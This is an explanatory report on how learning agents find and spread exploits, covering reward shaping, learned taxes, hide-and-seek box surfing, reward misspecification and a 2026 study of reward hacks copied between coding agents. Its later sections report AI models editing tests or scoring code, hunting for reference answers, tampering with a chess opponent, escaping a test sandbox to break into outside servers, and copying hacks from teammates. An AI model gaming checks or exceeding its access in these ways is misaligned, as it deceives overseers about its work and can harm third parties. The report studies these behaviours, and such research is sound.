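In Cleanup, agents collect apples from a field, but waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples from growing. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent does better by staying in the field while others clean. Harvest resembles the orchard game, except that its beam fines the agents it hits instead of removing them.

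Agents may earn their rewards at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The small guilt weight therefore has a larger effect than it suggests, because the penalty for a single reward recurs over many steps. If the running total keeps 95% of its value at each step, an apple that no other agent matches causes a penalty of 0.05 at the first step and about 1 in total, which cancels out the apple's reward.

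In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group's reward was much higher than with ordinary agents. Cleaning helps the other agents catch up, so an agent that is ahead quickly learns that cleaning reduces its guilt penalty. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider doesn't clean the water.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy greatly increased the number of apples the group collected, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined those that took too much, so the penalty for overharvesting came immediately rather than much later, when the apples ran out. Delaying the envy signal removed much of the benefit.

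With envy, the group collected many more apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines. In the two-agent example, a fine of 50 would leave the richer agent with −40 and the poorer one with 1. The poorer agent's shaped reward would rise from −38 to about −1, while the pair's total reward would fall from 12 to −39. If the other agent were envious too, its shaped reward would be −245, and it could raise this to about −41 by fining back. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the danger of retaliation leads punishers to avoid targeting one another.

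Guilt avoids these losses, but other agents can exploit it. A guilty agent that cleans while its selfish neighbours eat gets little in return, and the researchers found that most of the group has to be guilty for cooperation to last. A designer who controls every agent can arrange this, but it is much harder when other people train some of them.

### Learned taxes and how agents avoid them

A designer may prefer a central authority that charges every agent by the same rules. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a "planner" to set income taxes in a simulated economy while the agents who paid them were also learning. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They differ in how much they earn from each house, and work reduces their reward. An episode lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income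 brackets, and at the end, the program divides the tax equally among all the agents.

High taxes can stop agents from learning to work, as early penalties can in the factory. The researchers therefore first trained the agents without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%.

The planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity, which is the total income in an episode. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when every agent ends up with the same amount. Compared with an economy without taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Multiplying these averages gives an increase of about 31% in the planner's score. The score was also 16% higher than with a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Redistributing all income produced almost perfect equality but very low productivity,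 because agents had little reason to work.

In a later version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported an advantage of more than 12% over the Saez formula with four agents and 8.6% with ten. They also found that taxes can affect agents who don't pay them. When the rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices, trade and the incomes of the two least skilled agents fell, although neither agent earned enough to pay the higher rate.

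In both versions, high-income agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which lowered their total tax. If the rate is 40% on the first 10 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that, an agent that earns 10 in each of two years pays 4 each year, or 8 in total. An agent that earns all 20 in one year pays 4 on the first 10 and 1 on the rest, or 5 in total.

Alternating works because the rate falls as income rises. The table shows what happens to the same two agents under other rates.

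| Rate on the first 10, rate above 10 | Tax on 10 and 10 | Tax on 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10% | 8 | 5 |
| 25%, 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 10%, 40% | 2 | 5 |

A single tax rate removes the advantage of alternating between low and high incomes, and a rate that rises with income makes alternating more expensive. In the simulations, the 2021 planner's average tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower on income between 160 and 510, so agents could save by moving income into the higher range. The researchers saw no such avoidance when they used US federal tax rates, which rise with income.

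The saving partly comes from the other agents. If four agents share the tax revenue equally, an agent that pays 3 less also gets 0.75 less back, so it keeps 2.25. The other three each lose 0.75, although their own behaviour hasn't changed.

The planner's score already includes the effects of tax avoidance, because the agents learned to avoid taxes while the planner learned to set them. The avoidance therefore doesn't show that rates should always rise with income. Even with it, the learned taxes did better than the US rates in almost every setting, and preventing all avoidance would have sacrificed some equality or productivity. Taxing several years' income together might have removed that trade-off, because the timing of income would no longer matter.

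### What language models do when they can fine each other

In recent experiments, researchers have let language models fine one another. Most use prompted agents, which means the researchers explain the rules to a model and ask it to choose an action. They also give it the results of earlier rounds, but its weights don't change. Its cooperation therefore shows how it responds to a description of the game, and further training on the game's rewards could produce different behaviour.

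Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the members. Agents choose between a group that allows fines and rewards and one that doesn't. In the first group, an agent can spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or give that member 1.

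If all seven agents are in the group with fines, a member gets back about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. If each of the other six pays 1 token to fine it, it loses 18, which is enough to deter it. If only five do, it loses 15 and still has a small net gain. Each member would rather let the others pay for the fines, so punishment also has a free-rider problem.

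The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment. The table shows some of the results. The share of people who chose the group with fines is from the final rounds.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with fines | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
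| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever fined anyone. The threat of a fine may have influenced it, but it might have cooperated anyway, since the prompt didn't tell the agents to maximise their own tokens. The models trained for step-by-step reasoning contributed less than the others, and o1-mini contributed almost nothing in most rounds.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and seem less willing to cooperate without an incentive. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four games that each agent plays only once. The models defected throughout, with or without reasoning.

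Letting agents fine each other doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares public goods games with and without a stage in which agents can pay to punish others. In human experiments, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. With language models, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The agents didn't retaliate either, since how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave out in the next.

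*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with a form of opponent shaping. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. They could not impose fines and could punish a partner only by ceasing to cooperate, so the experiments did not test whether a trained model would pay to fine a defector or learn to use fines for its own advantage.

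### When punishment does raise cooperation

Despite these problems, punishment often works as intended. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), trained agents cooperated more when they could punish others, and more still when they could also choose their partners and see their reputations. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation than punishment by the agents directly involved, but direct punishment produced the highest total reward.

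One condition is that the fine must outweigh the gain from defecting. Tang, Kong and colleagues tested this in a public goods game with five agents. Each agent can keep 1 point or contribute it, and the program triples the pool and divides it equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the four others each fine a defector by δ, contributing is better when 4δ is above 0.4, so each fine must be above 0.1.

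In practice, the agents needed larger fines than the theory required. They cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost as much as 1.4 per fine. With fines of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less. When the punisher lost more, fines of 0.2 were still large enough in theory, but the loss made cooperation harder to learn.

Prompted agents can also set fines too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies, and successful strategies spread through the population. Defectors took over by the second round of this process when the language model chose the size of the penalties, but cooperative strategies took over when the researchers set higher penalties.

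Fines also have to reach the right agents. In Tang, Kong and colleagues' method, each agent uses a network to learn which actions by others reduce its own reward, and punishes the most harmful actions more heavily. Without this network, the group's reward in the coin game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. But the network identifies harm to one agent, which isn't always a violation. For example, an agent that takes the last apple from a tree may harm a rival without doing anything wrong.

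Agents also need a reason to punish. Giving them the option often isn't enough, as Tang, Kong and colleagues found with several standard learning methods. Their method uses a fixed formula to decide when an agent punishes and how severely, so agents can't learn to free-ride by leaving punishment to others. It also makes punishment less likely when earlier fines haven't reduced defection. This is reasonable for a designer who controls all the agents, but it doesn't show that self-interested agents would choose to punish.

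Contracts can deter defection without making agents give up reward to punish it. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, agents get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they agree that a lone defector must transfer 1.5 to the cooperator, each gets 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, so no transfer is ever needed. A fine of 1.5 that reduced the cooperator's own reward by 0.5 would be much less effective. A lone cooperator that imposed it would end up with −0.5, so an agent that expects the other to defect would still do better to defect.

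Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with repeated play, reputations and mediators, which are third parties that agents can ask to choose for them. Contracts and mediators led to the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when agents faced different partners. The researchers also simulated a population in which the models that earned the most became more common. This selection increased cooperation when the mechanisms were in place, whereas it would favour defectors in the original games. However, a contract works only if something outside the game can observe what the agents did and enforce the payments.

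## How agents find exploits in physics, boundaries and rules

Penalties, fines and taxes can deter only behaviour that somebody has noticed. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek and expected the contest to end after four strategies, but two more appeared much later. Because they recorded when the agents learned each strategy, the experiment is unusually good evidence of how agents find an exploit and why it can take so long.

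### What the agents could see and do

Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. Each round has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps, and the walls and rooms are in new random positions.

The agents are spheres. At each step, an agent can push itself horizontally, turn, and grab or lock an object just in front of it. A grabbed object stays attached until the agent lets go, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees anything within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view. It also has 30 sensors that measure distances in every direction.

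One neural network chose the actions for every agent on both teams, using only what that agent could observe. A second network, the critic, estimated each agent's future return and had access to the full state of the game during training. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, compares the critic's estimates with what happens. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than estimated and less likely if it was worse, and it limits how much the policy can change in each update.

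The unscored preparation phase lasts 96 steps. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward that far away still counts for about 83% of its value. A hider that starts dragging a box at the beginning of the round therefore gets most of the credit for staying hidden later.

### Six strategies

| Stage | New strategy | Rounds played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
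| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million rounds. All these figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues also write that their standard setup took about 132 million rounds, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth stage.

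The hiders needed only about 10 million rounds to respond to the ramps, probably because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes. The researchers thought this would be the final stage, since the hiders seemed to have removed the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. The seekers learned box surfing after another 270 million rounds.

The hiders learned to lock the boxes in response to box surfing, but this only partly worked. Their average reward kept falling afterward, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Teams of three locked only 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did, so in many rounds the seekers could still find a loose box to ride.

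### How two harmless rules made box surfing possible

To surf, a seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, jumps onto the box and grabs it. The seeker then pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it.

A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling it forward, because their feet push backward on it just as hard. But in the simulator, the program moves an agent by applying an external force to it, whether or not the agent is touching the floor. Grabbing a box ties it to the agent, so the same force moves both.

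One rule lets an agent push itself in mid-air, so it can steer a jump. Another lets it grab boxes, so it can build a fort. Neither rule causes much trouble alone, and a designer who tested them separately would probably approve both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

The hiders' own defence also contributed. Seekers need a ramp to climb onto the boxes, and they can still climb a ramp that has been locked in place. Moving the ramps far from the fort had worked because seekers couldn't carry them back, but a seeker on top of a box can cover that distance without coming down.

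OpenAI showed two other exploits involving ramps. Hiders used flaws in how the simulation handled contact between objects to force ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Contact is difficult to simulate because the program advances in small time steps, so two solid objects can overlap before it detects the collision and pushes them apart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case involving simulated soft robots. To save computing time, the program used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out also moved them along. The ramp exploits may have a similar cause.

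### Why competition finds rare strategies

An agent training alone has little to gain from searching further once it has a strategy that works well. In a competitive game, opponents can take away the reward that strategy earns.

Suppose the seekers can see a hider 75% of the time before the hiders learn to build forts. The seekers' average reward is then 0.5 per step, and a strategy that always keeps a hider in view would add another 0.5. Once the hiders seal their forts and lock the ramps, the seekers get −1 at every step, so the same strategy would add 2 per step. If a surfing seeker takes 50 steps to reach the fort, its team gains 188 points over the remaining 94 steps, before discounting.

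A seeker that is shut out gets −1 whatever it does, so trying unusual actions doesn't lower its reward. The training algorithm also included a small bonus for keeping actions varied.

Even so, a complicated strategy may take a huge number of attempts to discover. Suppose box surfing needs five actions in the right order, and a seeker that doesn't yet know the strategy gets each action right one time in 20. It would succeed about once in 3.2 million rounds, or 84 times in the 270 million rounds between ramp defence and box surfing. The real seekers had an advantage, because competition had already taught them to drag objects and climb ramps. They only had to combine these skills in a new way.

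Baker and colleagues compared competition with a more direct way to encourage exploration, a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The bonus worked well when the state included only the positions of boxes. When it included everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less, because they had many other ways to reach an unfamiliar state. Object movement is a crude measure of useful exploration, but the agents that played hide-and-seek also built shelters, while those given the bonus moved objects without any obvious purpose.

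Competition pushes agents towards strategies that defeat their current opponents. Seekers had no use for ramps until hiders built forts, and little use for box surfing while they could still push a ramp up to the fort. A flaw in the simulator can therefore exist for hundreds of millions of rounds without affecting the agents' behaviour.

### How the training setup affects what agents find

In Baker and colleagues' experiments, agents never learned ramp defence in the time allowed when each training batch held 8,000 or 16,000 recordings of ten steps each. They did learn it with batches of 32,000 or more, and needed a similar number of rounds at each of these larger sizes.

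One possible reason is that small batches often contain no examples of a rare success. If one recording in 10,000 shows such a success, a batch of 64,000 contains about six on average. A batch of 8,000 contains none about 45% of the time, so many updates would be based only on noise.

When the critic received only the agent's own observations, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps within the same computing budget. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a shared team lock could also greatly increase the amount of experience they needed. A designer who tests an environment with a small training run may therefore see none of the exploits that appear in the full run.

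The researchers also varied how much the game changed from round to round.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

Walls had the largest effect. Without them, lone hiders ran away behind boxes, but larger teams still reached the fourth stage, perhaps because they could share the building work.

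No agents learned box surfing in the games without walls, although the physics was the same. When hiders didn't build secure forts, seekers had no reason to learn to get over them. An environment that seems free of an exploit may just lack the opponents that would make the exploit worth finding.

### Five sources of exploits

DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted, and had collected about 60 examples by April 2020. Box surfing doesn't fit this definition easily, for the same reason it is hard to call reward hacking. Sorting exploits by the feature they depend on avoids this difficulty. The table gives one multi-agent example for each type of feature.

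| Source | What the agents did | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Seekers rode boxes to the hiders' fort | Agents could push themselves while off the ground |
| Boundaries | Simulated creatures ran around the edge of their world | Mates and food were easy to find there |
| Time limits | Hiders trapped the seekers before play began | The seekers couldn't move during preparation |
| Rules | A tic-tac-toe player made its opponents crash | A crash counted as a loss |
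| Scoring | A program deleted the files with the right answers | The test gave full marks when the files were missing |

These categories can overlap. Hiders that force a ramp out of the play area exploit both the physics and the boundary. In the tax simulation, agents that moved income between years exploited a time limit and a tax schedule with lower rates on higher incomes.

The last two cases in the table come from Lehman and colleagues, who collected stories from researchers using evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make slightly altered copies of the best-scoring programs, over many generations. They differ from reinforcement learning, but they also favour anything that raises the score. The organisers chose 32 of about 90 submissions for being surprising or instructive, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

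The tic-tac-toe player was a student entry in a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs had to get five in a row on an unlimited board. It used an evolved neural network that could request moves very far away. The other programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. As with box surfing, the exploit combined two reasonable rules, an unlimited board and a forfeit for any program that stopped working.

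GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it. In one experiment, a variant scored higher the closer its output was to the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, which gave every variant full marks. Because the variants shared the files, one variant's action changed the scores of all the others, even though they weren't competing in a game.

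In NERO, a video game in which players train teams of robots, players put walls around the robots to teach them to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls, so they reached the other side without learning to navigate.

Some surprising strategies exploit other agents instead of the environment. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, and could signal with a blue light. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up next to the poison, without exploiting any fault in the lights or the scoring.

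### The cannibals of Polyworld

Polyworld is an artificial-life simulation that Larry Yaeger created in the 1990s. Its creatures have small neural networks and can move, eat, fight and mate. Most versions have no reward function, but creatures that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes, so reproduction acts much like a reward.

In *Polyworld Movies*, a page of recordings with commentary, Yaeger describes early populations of "indolent cannibals" that hardly went anywhere. They mated with their neighbours, killed one another and ate the dead. Each newborn started with a good supply of energy, but its parents didn't give up any of their own.

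In a hypothetical case where a newborn has 100 units of energy and killing it takes 20, parents that eat it gain 80 units from nothing. If the parents have to provide the 100 units, they lose 20. Yaeger changed the rules so that parents gave each newborn a share of their own energy. He still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms, but the motionless colonies never came back.

To test whether the creatures were breeding children for food, Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures normally left behind. The colonies still formed, and he concluded that the main advantage of staying together was a steady supply of mates. Free energy for newborns would have helped whether or not creatures ate their young, because parents gave up no energy to reproduce. A designer who noticed only the cannibalism might have banned it and left most of the exploit in place.

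The creatures that ran around the edge could also find mates easily, by speeding up, slowing down or turning around to meet another runner. Runners that died left food along the route. The runners reproduced so quickly that they filled the world to its maximum population, which prevented creatures with other strategies from reproducing. The population limit was probably meant to keep the simulation manageable, but it also protected whichever strategy filled the world first.

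### More capable agents and flawed rewards

If exploits take skill to find, more capable agents should find more of them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and separately measured how well the agents did on the "true" reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

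Optimizing five of the nine flawed rewards eventually lowered the true reward, and larger networks tended to lower it more. In four of these cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

One of the sudden changes happened where cars from a side road join a highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the agent's reward depended on the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road, so that the more numerous highway cars never had to slow down.

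Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If the car merges at 10 metres per second and slows the others from 20 to 17, the average speed is 16.7. If it stays put, the average is 19.0, including its own speed of zero. On a one-kilometre road, merging gives an average journey of about 61 seconds. If the waiting car is stuck for ten minutes instead, the average is about 76 seconds.

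A small network may fail to find this strategy, so a designer who tests only small networks might think the reward is sound. Checking whether the two rewards usually rise together may not reveal the problem either, since Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tests, including some where the agents went on to exploit the difference between the rewards.

They also tried other ways of making agents more capable. In one Atari test, longer training at first raised both the true reward and the flawed one the agents were trained to maximize, then lowered the true one. Finer control over the cars' acceleration reduced the true reward while the flawed one stayed about the same. More testing for infections in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect. In these last two tests, the extra capability therefore didn't simply help the agents exploit the flawed reward.

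Greater capability sometimes helped. Another Atari test rewarded agents for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anything.

Three of the four sudden changes occurred in the traffic simulator, so it isn't clear how common they are elsewhere. Some of the results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions could be politically damaging, a factor they had deliberately left out of the agent's reward. Someone who cared only about health and the economy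 might prefer the larger network's policy.

These experiments also had only one learning policy, even when it controlled several cars. With several learners, greater capability could help some agents find exploits and others block them. The hide-and-seek results suggest that both can happen, since seekers learned to surf and hiders learned to lock the boxes. However, the hiders learned this defence later, and it often failed.

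### Language models that work out exploits during a task

The agents in these older experiments found exploits by trial and error over many rounds or generations. Researchers have since seen language models work out an exploit while attempting a task. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some recent models changed the tests or scoring code during programming and research tasks. Some also searched the task files for a reference answer and submitted it. The same year, Palisade Research asked models trained for step-by-step reasoning to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to delete or modify their opponent's software. The tic-tac-toe player also won by disabling its opponents, but an evolutionary search found that strategy.

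In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for information to help them do well on the test. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test.

These cases are consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, but they are weaker evidence for it than a controlled experiment would be. Newer models differ from older ones in training and tools as well as capability, and an incident report can't separate these effects. The cases also show that an exploit may no longer require a long search. The seekers needed hundreds of millions of rounds to find box surfing, whereas a model that can read the scoring code may find a flaw on its first attempt.

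## How an exploit spreads from one agent to others

Once one agent has found an exploit, other agents can start using it without repeating the search. They may share a neural network with the agent that found it. They may learn it because a partner's or rival's exploit changes which policies earn high reward. Or they may copy it from work they can see. Copying requires no further training, so it can happen after a designer has checked every agent separately.

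### Agents that share a network

Designers often use one neural network for several agents, so every agent's experience updates the same parameters. In hide-and-seek, a single network controlled both teams. When one seeker rode a box to a fort, the update made those actions more likely for every seeker in a similar position.

Sharing a network also makes it easier for agents to learn from a rare success. Suppose twelve agents each make 100 attempts between updates, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit. An agent with its own network has about a 10% chance of finding the exploit before its next update. If all twelve share a network, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and the update then changes the policy of all twelve.

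Agents with the same parameters can behave differently because a network's output depends on its input. For example, the two language-model agents described earlier shared parameters but had different instructions, and one became lazy while the other kept working.

Developers usually train a language model by running many copies on different tasks and using all the results to update one set of weights. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes a copy that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it into its answer. The copy received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour in the weights that all later copies used, including those with quite different tasks.

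### Adapting to an agent that exploits

Agents with separate networks can also push one another towards an exploit. Suppose two agents assemble products from a shared bin of parts, and a flaw in the scoring also rewards them for merely holding parts. If both assemble, they get 6 each. If one hoards parts while the other assembles, the hoarder gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both hoard, they get 3 each.

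Neither agent has a reason to hoard while the other assembles. But if A hoards more than half the time, perhaps because it is still exploring, B does better by hoarding too. Once both hoard, neither gains by being the only one to return to assembly. B adopts the exploit without seeing how A did it, because A's hoarding made the intended task less rewarding.

A rival may instead learn a defence, as the hiders did when they locked the boxes. Adaptation can therefore spread an exploit or contain it, depending on the rival's best response.

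### Coding agents that copy a teammate's work

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University studied copying in isolation in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained "source" agents on a flawed test system, then showed the agents' work to other models whose weights stayed fixed, so any spread had to come through the work itself.

The agents wrote programs for difficult competition problems, with 1,461 problems for training and 163 for testing. The test system had known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained four small open-weight models on about 47,000 invented documents that described these weaknesses and called exploiting them misaligned. The models then earned 4 points for passing the flawed tests and up to 1 point for laying out their reasoning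 correctly. All four learned to pass without solving the problems. The researchers chose two as sources, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the other on Gemma-3-12B.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only when a detector found one of the known tricks in its code, it passed the flawed evaluator, and it failed a second, strict evaluator. The strict evaluator ran the solution separately on the same inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones, so the known tricks did not work on it.

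Each condition rules out false positives that the others miss. A program might contain a trick that never runs, or one that makes no difference because the solution is correct anyway. It might also fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand, and all 400 were genuine.

The test can still miss other kinds of cheating. Some agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, which could pass the strict evaluator because it used the same test cases. The reported rates therefore cover only the known tricks.

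### Which models copied the hacks

In the main experiment, each target model saw three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions before writing its own. These examples were for other problems, and the prompt presented them as solutions from the team's shared library that had passed the automated tests. The table shows how often the targets' submissions were confirmed hacks.

| Target | Three examples, Qwen source | Ten examples, Qwen source | Ten examples, Gemma source |
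|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Six other open-weight models | 0.4% or less | 0.6% or less | 0.6% or less |

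The source models were much smaller than several of the models that copied their hacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's hacks spread more than the Gemma source's, which looked unrelated to the task, because they looked like supporting code a team might reuse.

The researchers also tested sources that had skipped part of the training. Those that skipped the documents spread no hacks, and those that skipped the reinforcement learning spread them in at most 2.1% of submissions. Both kinds rarely produced passing work, so the researchers gave them extra attempts before testing whether hacks spread. The experiment shows what can happen once a team includes an agent that hacks often, but not how often ordinary training would produce such an agent, since the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves.

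### Unable or unwilling

A low rate in the table could mean that a model was unable to copy most of the hacks, or that it could copy them but rarely did. A model that can copy only one hack in 200, and does so every time, would score 0.5%, the same as a model that can copy all of them but copies only one in 200. The first model might score far higher after an upgrade that made it better at coding.

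Two further experiments help separate these explanations. In one, the sources wrote plans in plain language for other models to carry out. Llama-3.3-70B produced no hacks after seeing ten of the Qwen source's submissions, but it produced them on 16.0% of problems when it had one attempt to follow that source's plan. Llama could evidently write a hack when a plan spelled out the method, so it may not have recognised the method in the examples. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, with a hack rate of 6.4% from plans and 84.9% from examples.

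In the other experiment, a target whose first submission failed received the test results and could revise its work for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced at least one hack in 24.9% of these cases. This figure covers several attempts at problems the model had already failed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4% in the table, but it shows that GPT-5.5 could use the hacks and sometimes did when its own solution failed.

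The way models share work also affects how exploits spread. Hu and colleagues had a source model and a target model solve the same series of problems and record their submissions and results in a shared memory. Unlike the library of examples, this memory also included the target's own work. When Qwen was the source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 28.7% of its submissions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4.3%.

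### When hacks grow or die out along a chain

The researchers then removed the source after one step. They arranged six copies of a target model in a chain, and each copy saw only passing submissions from the one before it. When the chains worked on all 163 problems, correct solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems the model solved in at most half of its attempts, hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in some.

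Hu and colleagues derived a condition for a small share of hacks to grow:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees. θ₁ is the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ is the probability that an agent passes without a confirmed hack after seeing no hacked examples.

If a small share x of the previous agent's passing submissions are hacks, the next agent sees a hack with a probability of about kx. It therefore produces hacks at a rate of about kθ₁x and other passing submissions at a rate of u₀. The share of hacks among its passing submissions is about Rx, where R = kθ₁/u₀, so the share grows from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

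Suppose an agent sees five examples and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If the agent passes hard problems without hacking 25% of the time, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2, and hacks grow from a 1% share to about 2%, then 4%. If it passes easier problems without hacking 80% of the time, R is about 0.63, and the share falls from 1% to about 0.6%, then 0.4%. So a more capable agent can slow the spread by solving more problems without hacking, or speed it up if it is also better at copying hacks.

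The theorem assumes that agents draw their examples at random, respond to them in a fixed way and never hack without first seeing a hack. It also applies only when hacks make up a small share of the pool. For example, if agents copy a hack only after seeing it at least twice, R is zero and a few hacks would die out, but hacks could still take over if they already made up half the pool.

The researchers estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hacked example included comments justifying the hack. Without the comments, the estimate was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chains. Ten examples from the sixth agent in one of these chains led Qwen3-235B to hack in 87.1% of its submissions, compared with 15.6% for the original Gemma source.

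The researchers also tested directly whether correct work dilutes hacks, by adding solutions that had passed the strict evaluator. They predicted from their estimates of θ₁ and u₀ that hacks would stop spreading when these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates for sharing. Hacks became more common with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. Each condition had only three runs, but the result fits the theorem well.

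### Who gets the work and what review catches

An exploit can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. In another experiment, a model acting as manager assigned each problem to one of four coders, with instructions to get problems solved correctly at low cost. It could see each coder's previous submissions, size, cost, and pass rate on the flawed tests. Several managers chose the hacking coder more often than an otherwise identical entry for a clean version of the same model, even when they had no information about size or cost.

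The managers weren't hacking, but the flawed tests made the source agent look more competent than it was. If agents share their submissions, giving the source agent more work also exposes its teammates to more hacks.

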